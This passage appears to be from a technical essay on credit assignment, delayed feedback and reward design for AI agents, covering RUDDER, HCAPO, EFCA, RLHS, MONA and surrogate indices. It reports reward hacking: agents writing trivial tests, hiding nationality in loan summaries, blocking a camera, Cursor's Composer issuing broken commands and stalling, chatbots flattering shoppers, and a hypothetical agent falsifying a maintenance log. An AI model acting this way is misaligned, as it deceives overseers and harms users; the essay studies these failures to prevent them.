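In the first version of the example, the forecast starts at 0.5, jumps to 1 when the agent picks the good bearing, and stays there. The bearing choice gets +0.5 and the other 49 steps get nothing. The changes in the forecast add up to the final forecast minus the starting one, and RUDDER adds any remaining difference from the true return at the end. Each episode's total reward is therefore unchanged, and so is the best policy, even if the forecasts are poor. Poor forecasts only slow learning, by attaching reward to the wrong steps.

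The forecaster can also predict the return correctly but credit the wrong event. If the machine's vibration log shows near the end of the month that the bearing is sound, the forecaster can predict the return from the log alone, and the credit goes to the log entry instead of the purchase. Arjona-Medina and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the forecaster the differences between successive states, so that it has to keep the purchase in memory.

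In tests on 52 Atari games, a learner with RUDDER learned faster than the same learner without it on 32 games and had higher final scores on 29. The gains were clearest in games with long delays, such as Bowling, but modest overall. RUDDER's forecaster also takes time to train and struggles with very long sequences.

*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) reports how many episodes such a method took on a problem much like the bearing. The agent decides whether to repair a watch, and that single decision determines the return 50 steps later. RUDDER needed 3,327 episodes on average to decide correctly about 95% of the time, while Selvakumar's own method needed 1,532. Selvakumar's method tests which parts of the recorded state change more often after one action than another, and gives credit only at those points. The test works because the problem is small and the learner sees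 all of it. For a language-model agent, Selvakumar had to replace the test with a rule that favors tool calls that change something. Success rose from 35% to 46%, but each method had only one training run, so luck could explain the difference.

Hindsight credit assignment, a method from Harutyunyan and colleagues, compares the probability π that the agent would take an action before the outcome is known with the probability *h* that it took that action given the outcome. The ratio *h*/π measures how relevant the action was to the outcome. By Bayes' rule, it equals the probability of the outcome after that action divided by the probability of the outcome overall.

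Suppose the agent buys the good bearing 20% of the time, and the line runs without stopping in 90% of months with a good bearing and 40% of months with a poor one. Overall, the line runs without stopping in half of months. The good bearing was in use in 36% of those months, so its ratio is 36/20, or 1.8. The poor bearing's ratio is 64/80, or 0.8. The ratio for a box of pens is 1, because the agent's choice of pens is unrelated to whether the line stops. The learner multiplies the reward by the ratio minus 1, so the pens get no credit, no matter when in the month the agent bought them.

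The learner can also use one outcome to update its estimates for actions the agent didn't take. For example, after an uninterrupted month with a poor bearing, it can still raise its estimate for the good one. But it has to estimate *h* from experience, and a rare outcome provides few examples. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still listed learning these probabilities from limited data as an open question.

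### Credit for single steps in language-model agents

In 2026, several research groups adapted these ideas to language-model agents. HCAPO, EFCA and CCPO credit each step separately, and their developers tested all three on the same two benchmarks. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks, such as cleaning an object and putting it away. WebShop is a simulated store with more than a million products, where the agent has to buy one that fits a description. According to Zhang, typical tasks in both take 5 to 20 turns.

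*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCAPO, which uses the language model to estimate *h*. After a successful attempt, the learner adds the outcome to the model's prompt and scores each of the model's actions by the probability the model now assigns to it. It divides each action's score by the average score in that attempt, limits the ratio to a fixed range, and multiplies the return by it. It then scales the result and adds it to the usual GRPO credit. This adds about 8% to training time, because the model only scores existing text. Trained agents finished WebShop tasks in about 5.8 steps instead of 7.8, which suggests that the extra credit discouraged unnecessary steps.

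The original ratio, from Harutyunyan and colleagues, divides by the probability of the same action before the outcome is known, while HCAPO divides by an average over other actions. Suppose the model assigns a routine step a probability of 0.95 whether or not it is given the outcome. The original ratio is 1, so the step earns no extra credit. If the average score in the attempt is 0.5, HCAPO's ratio is 1.9 before the limit applies. HCAPO may therefore reward predictable steps as well as useful ones. Zhang adds that the model's assessment of which steps mattered is a guess until someone checks it by rerunning the task, because knowing the outcome doesn't separate a good decision from a lucky one.

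EFCA relies on the simulator's replies instead of the model's judgment. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, give a step +1 if the reply shows progress, as in "You pick up," −1 if it shows failure, as in "Nothing happens," and 0 otherwise. A second score penalizes a run of recent steps without progress. The learner then multiplies the step's return by

w = 1 + λ(α × reply score + β × history score)

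and keeps *w* within fixed limits. (These are new uses of λ and α.) With the best value that Huo and colleagues found for each setting, a step that makes progress has a weight of 1.6, a failed step 0.4, and the latest in a run of failures 0.08. EFCA assumes that the environment replies at once and that the reply is a fair guide to progress. An online store's reply to the order for twelve boxes would have been "Order confirmed."

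*Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (CCPO; Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) finds the moments in other attempts at the same task when the agent saw exactly the same thing, and takes a weighted average of the returns that followed. (Zhang's survey covers a different method with the same initials.) The weights favor moments with a similar history, because an agent in front of an empty toilet-paper holder is in a better position if it is already carrying a roll. A step's credit has two parts: how much better its attempt did than this average, and how much the estimated value rose over the next two steps. CCPO needs situations that recur, which happens often in a small simulated house but rarely in a company's correspondence with its suppliers.

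The table shows success rates in percent for GRPO and then for each method. All three groups trained the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 72.8 → 87.0 | 77.6 → 91.4 | 56.8 → 68.5 | 66.1 → 73.8 |
| EFCA | 77.9 → 95.3 | 83.3 → 96.0 | 71.4 → 75.9 | 75.0 → 78.9 |
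| CCPO (better of two variants) | 75.3 → 96.9 | 82.0 → 97.4 | 56.5 → 75.0 | 72.9 → 79.4 |

Every method beats GRPO in every column, which is good evidence that crediting individual steps helps on tasks like these. The table doesn't support a ranking of the three, because GRPO's score for the small model on WebShop ranges from 56.5% to 71.4%, a wider gap than most of the gains. The research groups may have allowed different numbers of steps. EFCA also builds on an earlier step-level method. Without EFCA's reweighting, the small model reaches 92.0% on ALFWorld, so the reweighting adds only 3.3 points of the 17.4-point gain. GiGPO, a 2025 method that compares steps taken in the same state, comes within about a point of HCAPO on both benchmarks with the 7B model.

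ALFWorld also leaves little room for improvement. Han and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96.4% on it without any training on the task, but only 49.2% on WebShop.

All three methods depend on successful attempts, which are scarce at the start of training. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sampled attempts by the 1.5B model on several long tasks and found that 96.5% failed. In 85.6% of the groups of attempts, none succeeded. GRPO gives no credit in such a group because every reward equals the average. HCAPO has no successful outcome to put in the prompt, the second part of CCPO's credit disappears, and EFCA's weight has no effect if a failed attempt earns zero. Yet 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts did something useful. TRCA therefore scores steps against checklists that a language model writes before training, with items such as whether a step revealed a relevant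 fact or completed part of the task.

### When the result is labeled but late

When an invoice carries an order number, the agent needs no credit assignment because the number identifies the order, but it still has to make choices before the invoice arrives. Researchers study this kind of delay with bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. They measure performance by regret, which is how much more the learner would have earned by choosing the single best option every time.

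Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that the cost of delay depends on how the payoffs arise. If each option's payoffs are random draws from a distribution that stays the same, delay adds to regret:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ × Gᵢ

Here Δᵢ is how much worse option *i* is than the best one on average, and Gᵢ is the expected maximum number of results for option *i* that are outstanding at once. If an adversary may choose the payoffs, delay multiplies regret. When *f*(*n*) is the limit on regret over *n* choices without delay, and *G* the expected maximum number of results outstanding overall,

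regret with delay ≤ (G + 1) × f(n / (G + 1))

The purchasing agent places 40 orders an hour and receives each invoice a day later, so it has 960 results outstanding. Suppose it chooses between two suppliers, and one costs $5 more per order on average. If prices vary randomly, the delay adds at most $5 × 960, or $4,800, to the agent's costs, however long it works. Over a year of 350,400 orders, that is about 1.4 cents per order.

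Now suppose the prices can change in any way, and that without delay, the limit on regret is $5 times the square root of the number of orders. For a year's orders, that is about $3,000. With 960 results outstanding, the limit is 31 times as high, or about $92,000.

The difference comes from how informative a late result is. With random payoffs, an old result is as informative as a new one, so delay hurts the learner only through the choices it makes before results arrive. Joulani and colleagues prove this by storing results in a queue for each option and feeding them to an ordinary learner as it needs them. The delay doesn't affect the ordinary learner, because the order of random draws doesn't matter. While the queue for the chosen option is empty, the agent repeats that choice, and the number of repeats can't exceed the number of results outstanding.

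If prices can change arbitrarily, an old result may not help with the next choice. The proof for this case uses 961 separate learners in rotation, each of which waits for its own last result before choosing again. No learner faces a delay, but each has only about 365 orders a year to learn from and shares nothing with the others. Each learner's regret is at most about $95, which across all 961 adds up to roughly the $92,000.

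These are upper bounds, so the actual loss from delay may be smaller. Joulani and colleagues had matching lower bounds only for problems in which the learner eventually finds out the reward every option would have given. Researchers are still working on harder versions, including the adversarial problems in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (November 2026), where each choice also affects the next situation.

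Both formulas depend on the number of missing results, so the bound on regret rises with how fast the agent acts as well as with the delay.

The result for random payoffs also assumes that the length of a delay is unrelated to the outcome, but in business the two are often related. A successful sale settles within days, while a chargeback may take two months. If 5% of a supplier's orders end in a dispute and no dispute appears within 30 days, the supplier appears to have no disputes for its first month. A learner can avoid this error by judging only orders old enough for nearly all their disputes to have appeared, but it then has to wait longer for feedback.

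### One history and no reset

An agent's real work gives a company much less information to learn from than a simulator would. GRPO, its successors and the training in SMB Bench all compare several attempts from the same starting point. The filter company can't rerun October, so it sees only one outcome. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) notes that a learner must often assign credit from a single history, although fair credit would also account for other outcomes that chance could have produced.

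Zhang shows that if a tester can reset to the same state, try two actions from it and keep everything afterward under the same rules, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the effect of choosing one action over the other. Without a reset, a text record may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or harmed.

Zhang's proof of this applies to the bearing example. Suppose the machine vibrates in half of all months, which the mechanic notices but the records don't show. The agent buys a premium bearing in exactly those months, on the mechanic's advice, and the line never stops. Standard bearings might have failed in the months with vibration, in which case premium bearings help. Or standard bearings might have worked every time, and a premium one would have jammed the machine in a month without vibration. The records are identical in both cases, so no method can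 tell from them which is true. RUDDER's forecast would never change, and the hindsight ratio would be 1 for every purchase, because every month ended the same way.

To tell these cases apart, the company needs months in which the choice of bearing doesn't depend on the vibration. It could record the vibration and compare months in which it was similar, provided the agent sometimes buys each kind of bearing in both conditions. It could also let the agent choose at random when either bearing would be acceptable, and record when it did. Gemini 4 Argon got such a comparison by accident in SMB Bench, because it protected only some of its customers at first.

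Choosing actions at random can take a long time to reveal their effects. If a good bearing raises the chance of an uninterrupted month from 45% to 55%, the company needs about 400 monthly results before the difference is twice its standard error. One production line would take 33 years to produce that many. A company with 400 similar lines could measure the difference in a month, as long as the same storm or strike didn't affect them all.

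Reports on step-level credit measure delay in steps, which can be a very poor guide to how many days a business has to wait. An ALFWorld attempt may have up to 50 steps between the first action and the reward, but a simulator can run through them without waiting for real-world events.

Han and colleagues trained their agents in 150 rounds of 128 attempts, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. If every result took 30 days to arrive, the training would take more than 12 years, even with all the attempts in a round running side by side. Better credit assignment can reduce the number of rounds, but not the 30-day wait in each. New rounds could start before the old results arrive, but the learner would then be correcting a policy that the agent no longer follows.

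## Should training feedback wait for the consequences?

A company that can't wait a month for each round of training can reward the agent before the results are in. A person or another model judges each action right away, much as users click a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer. The company can also reward the real outcome whenever it arrives, or simulate the outcome and reward that. Immediate judgments can reward actions that look good at the time but turn out badly. An agent trained on outcomes may still learn to make bad results look good.

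### What waiting costs

Suppose a bearing's quality shows only after 90 days. An agent that waits for each result before changing its policy gets about four rounds of learning a year. If the company starts a new round every day instead, the policy changes 90 times between an action and the correction based on its result.

Cursor trains its coding agent's model, Composer, on the reactions of real users in a cycle of about five hours, so the model it updates is almost the same as the one that produced the data. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. But both of these outcomes appear quickly. A bug that surfaces three months after an edit would appear about 430 rounds later, far too late to affect the round that rewarded the edit.

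*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers still rely heavily on immediate ratings, which miss harms that build up over repeated use. It cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI brought early productivity gains and a gradual loss of expertise. Training directly on an outcome that takes a year to measure would allow only one round of training a year.

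### The case for hindsight

Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. But someone who rates shopping advice before the goods arrive is rating how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define the problem in terms of the user's utility, *U*, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow the conversation:

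foresight value = expected U, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected U, given what a separate world model predicts

The user's belief depends on what the chatbot said, but the world model, a language model that simulates what happens next, can run without the conversation in its prompt. The chatbot's words then affect what the user buys, but not the estimate of how well that product will serve the user. A false claim is therefore rewarded only if it leads to a good purchase.

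Liang and colleagues also show that if the simulation stops after *N* steps, the largest possible error from stopping is proportional to γ to the power *N* + 1. With γ at 0.9, 22 extra steps cut it by about 90%. This maximum doesn't include mistakes in the steps that were simulated.

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) was tested on a shopping chatbot. The chatbot sees a table with the price and eight features of each of three products, such as televisions. A simulated shopper, who can't see the features, has a requirement such as 8K resolution, asks questions, and buys one product or none. Under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the shopper compares two conversations and picks the better one. Under RLHS, the shopper learns whether the purchase met the requirement before making that comparison. Llama-3.1-70B served as both the shopper and the world model,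 and the chatbots were smaller Llama models.

Utility is 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the requirement. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a shopper who pays $1,500 when a suitable set costs $1,000 scores 0.67. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1. These are the results for Llama-2-7B with two training algorithms, PPO, which keeps generating new answers during training, and DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons:

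| Feedback | Algorithm | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | PPO | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Immediate | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| After a simulated outcome | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of shoppers bought something that failed their requirement, yet satisfaction was almost perfect. Hindsight removed most of the gap between satisfaction and utility. The resulting adviser was still not very good, scoring only 0.18 more than a shopper would get by buying nothing. The third row is relevant to companies without a strong simulator, because a 7-billion-parameter model was accurate enough to make utility positive.

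Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots based on Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and one on hindsight feedback. Before learning the outcome, people rated the two about equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the immediate-feedback chatbot and 3.69 for the hindsight chatbot. Afterward, the immediate-feedback chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the hindsight chatbot's was 3.71. The regret rate was 64% with the immediate-feedback chatbot and 23% with the hindsight chatbot. Participants were given their requirements and learned the outcome in the same session, so the study shows the effect of knowing the outcome but not of living with a purchase for months.

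*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that RLHF made models more indifferent to the truth. But it used the models that Liang and colleagues had trained, so it adds new measurements of the same training runs and is not an independent replication.

### The case for foresight

The longer a reward takes to arrive, the more an agent can do to influence it. In 90 days the purchasing agent places 86,400 orders, and any of them might affect the figure that determines its reward. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses the multi-step kind, in which one action sets up a later payoff. Such a plan is hard to detect when each step looks harmless.

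Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), changes what the agent tries to maximize:

ordinary reinforcement learning: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA: r₁ + approval

As before, r₁ is the next reward. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without observing what the action led to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer.

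An agent has a control incentive over something if it could do better on its objective by controlling it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, at each step, an ordinary agent has control incentives over the present and all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has them only over the present state, reward and approval. The MONA agent therefore gains nothing by preparing a trick that brings reward later.

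Farquhar and colleagues tried both kinds of training in three environments:

- **Writing tests and code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes ten tests for a programming problem, then code that has to pass them. Another model checks that the tests are correct, but not that they are thorough. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. The MONA agent earned less reward but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.
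- **Loan applications.** The agent rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicts the right answer and cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, and described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.
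- **Camera and boxes.** On a small grid, the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The ordinary agent blocked the camera with one box and collected the reward twice, while the MONA agent pushed in a single box.

These environments were built to make cheating possible, and in the programming task the prompt told the model to be a bad programmer so it had room to improve. They show that the mechanism works, but not how often agents would find such tricks in ordinary work.

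Rewards based on real use have also led to exploits in a commercial product, Cursor's Composer. According to daily.dev's summary, Composer learned to issue broken commands to avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. These tricks are simpler than the hidden nationality. An overseer would need to recognize that a question is pointless to discourage it.

### Both methods on one purchase

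Suppose the purchasing agent buys either a good bearing or a poor one and writes the manager a note about its choice. It can also change the maintenance log beforehand so that breakdowns count as planned maintenance. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| Agent's plan | Manager's rating on day 1 | Logged result on day 90 | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the good bearing and describe it honestly | 7 | 8 | 8 |
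| Buy the poor bearing and praise it | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Change the log, buy the poor bearing and describe it honestly | 4 | 9 | 2 |

Immediate ratings teach the agent to praise poor bearings. Waiting 90 days removes the reward for that praise but teaches the agent to change the log. With MONA, the only reward for changing the log is the manager's approval of the change, and the manager sees no reason for it. But the manager also approves the purchase before the outcome is known, so the agent is still rewarded for praising poor bearings.

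Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, such as telling people what they want to hear, and that the agent keeps an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval. They describe RLHS as fixing a single-step problem but creating a risk of multi-step ones. For future superhuman systems, they would keep feedback based on foresight and address flattery through scalable oversight, methods that help people judge work they couldn't assess unaided.

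People disagree about this partly because they have different agents in mind. A shopping chatbot that recommends a television has little chance to tamper with how the television performs, so it works well to rate the advice after the buyer has used the television. An agent with write access to a maintenance log can change the evidence used to rate it, and a later rating gives it more time to do so.

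### Can a simulated outcome prevent both faults?

A simulator could predict breakdowns from the bearing's specifications alone, with no access to the agent's note or the log. On the first day, it would score the three plans 8, 2 and 2, so the honest plan would win.

The result depends on what the simulator leaves out. If it reproduced the whole plant, including the altered log, and took the reward from the log, the third plan would score 9 again. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent has no incentive to exploit real-world features that a simulator lacks, but a perfect simulator restores nearly all the incentives of ordinary training. Making a simulator more realistic can therefore improve its forecasts while making it less effective at preventing tampering. The designer has to choose an outcome that the agent can't alter, such as physical breakdowns, which requires some idea of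 what the agent might alter.

The independence that Liang and colleagues rely on is also easier to achieve for advice than for action. In the shop, the outcome depends on the shopper's choice, so the world model can evaluate the purchase without using the chatbot's words. When an agent changes a log or sends an email, the simulator has to use the agent's output, because that output is the action it evaluates.

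Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment shows what can go wrong when a simulated outcome replaces the overseer's approval. A frozen copy of the model read the agent's summary and made the loan decision, and the agent was rewarded if the decision was right. Although the agent was still trained one step at a time, it learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, because that steered the frozen model to the rewarded answer.

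The company could combine the methods by training one step at a time, using the specification-based simulator to score the choice of bearing and having the manager approve or reject changes to the log. Neither praise nor the log would then add to the reward. Neither group tested this combination, and it would fail if the manager approved the change to the log or the simulator misjudged the bearings.

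### When the simulator is wrong

In RLHS, the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot can't increase them by exaggerating. But the errors can still do harm. If a simulator overrates one brand of bearing, the agent will learn to buy that brand, and the better it learns, the more reliably it will do so.

People are harder to simulate well than products. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare them. When the simulated user was a language model told to play a person, people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. When they first trained the simulator on real users' messages, the figure was 58%. Using a larger model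 to play the user didn't help in their automated tests.

Liang and colleagues also used a role-playing shopper, yet their chatbot did well with real people, probably because whether a television has 8K resolution doesn't depend on how lifelike the shopper is. Suh and colleagues found the largest differences between simulators in creative writing and no significant difference in mathematics and coding, where there is usually a correct answer. Simulated outcomes therefore seem safer to use for questions with a factual answer, such as the condition of a bearing, than for human responses, such as a customer's loyalty.

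In training, *CollabLLM* (2025) scores each reply by simulating how the conversation might continue, and it reports 18.5% better task performance on average than its baselines. Language models can also judge whether such training carries over to other simulated users. But *MIMESIS* (2026), whose test used nine simulated users and no people, warns that simulators from different developers may share the same biases.

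The best way to check simulated outcomes is to compare them with real ones that have already arrived. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) did this for Ash, a mental health chatbot, where the late outcome is whether a user returns. It compared simulated results with those of 16 live experiments. Where both showed a significant change, they agreed on its direction 86% of the time. Because the simulator is sometimes wrong, Zhu and colleagues use it to screen new versions and then test the chosen one on real users. The version they released increased returns.

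Their simulated tests also exposed two failures. One training method produced a chatbot that kept repeating a filler word, yet it scored well on predicted returns because the prediction was wrong. In another test, choosing replies only for how much users would agree with them achieved 95% of the best mix's gain in predicted returns. This would be a problem even with a perfect prediction, because people may return to a chatbot that flatters them without being any better off.

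A company can also use recorded events instead of invented ones. In *ReLiveGym* (2026), agents work through weeks of replayed real events, and after each simulated day their memory receives their past commitments and how they turned out. The agents get real outcomes without waiting for them. Replay suits forecasts and alarms, which don't change the recorded events, but a recording can't show how a supplier would have responded to an order that nobody placed.

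### When the overseer can't foresee

MONA needs an overseer who can tell which actions will turn out well, and the agent gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its winning match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to top players but proved brilliant. An overseer who rated it at once would probably have discouraged it. That would have had no benefit, since the rules of Go define winning exactly. With a purchasing agent, an order that the overseer doesn't understand could be either an excellent decision or the first step of a reward hack.

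Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. Agents now take on much longer tasks, which weakens that advice, but companies still have little reason to adopt the method. It helps most when reward hacking goes unnoticed, and a company that hasn't noticed any hacking sees only that the MONA agent earns less reward. A fair comparison would have to follow the work of the MONA agent and an ordinarily trained one for months, for instance by counting the bugs their code later causes.

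A trained model could take over some of the overseer's work. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in the environment with the camera and boxes. In the data that Farquhar's team released, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes. The MONA agent never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the ideal approval with predictions from simple models trained to recognize intended and cheating behavior. The best version never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

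That zero is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely manages to do anything has few chances to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might make the agent competent or bring the cheating back.

An agent can also be trained partway between MONA and ordinary training, by counting real rewards over the next *M* steps and using approval in place of later rewards. In the camera environment, Farquhar and colleagues found that longer horizons made cheating more likely but helped when the approval was noisy. Even with very noisy approval, at least one horizon gave good results without cheating. For the purchasing agent, a horizon of 1,000 orders would include the invoice, which arrives 960 orders later, so the agent could learn from the twelve boxes. It would exclude the breakdowns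 logged months afterward, which would remove most of the reward for changing the log.

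## What can an overseer check before the outcome is known?

A bearing that will fail after 90 days may vibrate or run hot in its first week. If those signs are reliable, an overseer can use them to stop the agent from buying more of the same bearings, almost three months before the first breakdown. The signs are reliable only if they reflect everything that matters about the bearing and the agent hasn't learned to produce good readings from faulty bearings.

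### When an early measurement can replace a late outcome

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out the usual condition for a surrogate: among cases with the same early measurement, the action makes no further difference to the late outcome. In symbols,

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

where *Y* is the late outcome, *S* the early measurement and *W* the action. If a cheap bearing and an expensive one vibrate equally in the first week, they must be equally likely to fail by day 90.

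A single measurement seldom captures everything an action does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several into an index, which is the late outcome that past records would lead one to expect from all of them together. Suppose the filter company's old maintenance records show that the 90-day failure rate rises by 4 percentage points for each extra millimeter per second of vibration, and by 1 point for each extra degree of heat. The company now fits cheap bearings to half of its machines, which it picks at random. After a week, those machines vibrate 1.5 mm/s more than the others and run 3 degrees warmer. The predicted effect is

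4 × 1.5 + 1 × 3 = 9

so the company can expect the cheap bearings to add 9 percentage points to the failure rate, and it learns this 83 days early.

The prediction can still be wrong. The cheap bearing may have a weak seal that lets in dust after a month, which readings from the first week wouldn't show. The old records may come from slower machines. The readings and the failures may also share a hidden cause, a problem that *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) tries to solve. For example, careful mechanics align machines well, which reduces vibration, and also replace worn parts early. Quiet machines then fail less often partly because of who maintains them, which fitting a quieter bearing doesn't change. At worst, an action improves the surrogate but harms the late outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

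Athey and colleagues tested their index on Greater Avenues to Independence, a California program from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. Researchers had followed the participants for nine years. In Riverside, 4,405 people had been randomly assigned to the program and 1,040 to a comparison group. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later results and tried to predict them. They built the index from the early employment, earnings and welfare payments of 13,725 people at three other sites, and ignored whether each person had been in the program.

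Over the nine years, the program raised the average employment rate in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points. The table shows two ways of estimating that figure early. One assumes that the average effect so far will last, and the other uses the index.

| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
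| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The program's effect was large at first and then faded, so the average over the first six quarters was almost twice the true figure. The index came within 0.3 points of that true figure because its weights reflect how much of an early gain usually lasts. After only one quarter, however, the index was far too low.

Athey and colleagues had the later results, so they could also check their assumptions. Among people with the same record in the first quarter, those in the program still did 5.2 points better over the nine years, so one quarter of data left out most of the program's effect. With six quarters of data, the difference fell to 0.4 points. The assumption that Riverside resembled the other sites was wrong, since people with the same early record and background worked about 1.1 points less there. The prediction still held, perhaps because a gap that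 affects both groups equally cancels out when they are compared.

A company that needs the index can't run these checks, because its late outcomes haven't arrived. Without the assumption that the early measurements capture the whole effect, six quarters of data are compatible with anything from an 18.6-point loss to a 12.4-point gain. So the company needs finished trials of similar actions to show that the assumption is reasonable.

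Online platforms run thousands of tests a year and rarely wait for the final result, so they rely on early measurements. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities agreed that, in their experience, an effect seldom changes direction over time. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The early estimates in Riverside also had the right direction. That may be enough to decide whether to continue with something, but not how much to pay for it.

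The choice of early measurement also matters when a company decides which customers to target. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a rule designed to maximize revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. By contrast, once the first month had passed, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue.

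### When the agent earns its reward from the surrogate

Suppose 5% of bearings with a low vibration reading on day 7 fail within 90 days, compared with 30% of those with a high reading. To avoid waiting 90 days, the company rewards the agent for low readings. The agent can get a low reading by paying $80 more for a good bearing, or by ordering a $5 tub of thick grease that reduces vibration in any bearing for two weeks. Both earn the same reward, so an agent that also tries to save money learns to order grease.

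| Purchase | Reading on day 7 | Predicted failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good bearing | Low | 5% | 5% |
| Poor bearing | High | 30% | 30% |
| Poor bearing and thick grease | Low | 5% | 30% |

The old records were accurate, but they came from a time when nobody used the grease. Athey and colleagues describe the same failure in advertising. Clicks predict purchases as long as advertisements are informative, but a clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people who aren't interested in the product. They suggest adding a second measurement, such as time spent on the website. A temperature sensor might expose the grease in the same way, until the agent finds something that lowers both readings.

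In an example from Sigerson and colleagues, a platform company may find that users who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, and start sending notifications every 7 days. More people then return on day 7, but their return is no longer evidence that they like the product. Facebook has measured how such a gain can reverse. For a random group of users, it switched off some of the rules that kept low-quality posts down, including those against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else.

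The 95% agreement at Netflix may therefore not hold for an agent in training, which tries thousands of ways to raise the number that determines its reward. Using the vibration reading to trigger an inspection is safer than including it in the reward.

### Late labels in fraud detection

An overseer can also learn from past cases to recognize bad actions, but the outcomes of the newest cases aren't known yet. Banks have this problem with card fraud. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay in a working system. The bank blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, and it took a week to ten days to block the large majority. Some cases take even longer to resolve because, as *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) notes, cardholders need time to notice a theft and file a dispute.

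Investigators can label payments sooner than complaints do, but only a few of them. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a day, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its detector flags the 100 most suspicious, and investigators find that 60 of them are fraud. The bank now has reliable labels for those 100 payments, but for the other 99,900 it relies on complaints that may take a week or more. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) summarizes a strategy developed by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, which trains the detector on both the recent investigated alerts and the older payments whose labels have had time to arrive. If the bank pooled the two sets, each day's 100 alerts would have little influence among 100,000 older payments, so it can instead train one model on each set and average their scores.

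Both kinds of data are biased. Fraud makes up 60% of the investigated payments but 0.2% of all payments, so a model trained only on alerts would predict fraud far too often. Investigators also check only the payments the detector flags. If thieves switch to small payments at gas stations and these get low scores, the detector gets no examples of them labeled as fraud until cardholders complain. The older data includes those complaints, but it describes the fraud of ten days ago, and it labels a theft as genuine spending if the cardholder never reads the statement. If a company reviews only the orders its monitor flags, its reviews will likewise miss any bad orders the monitor doesn't flag.

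The bank can gather more evidence while it waits. More than 90% of the compromised cards had another transaction within a day of the first fraud, so the bank can score Monday's payment again on Tuesday using the card's later transactions.

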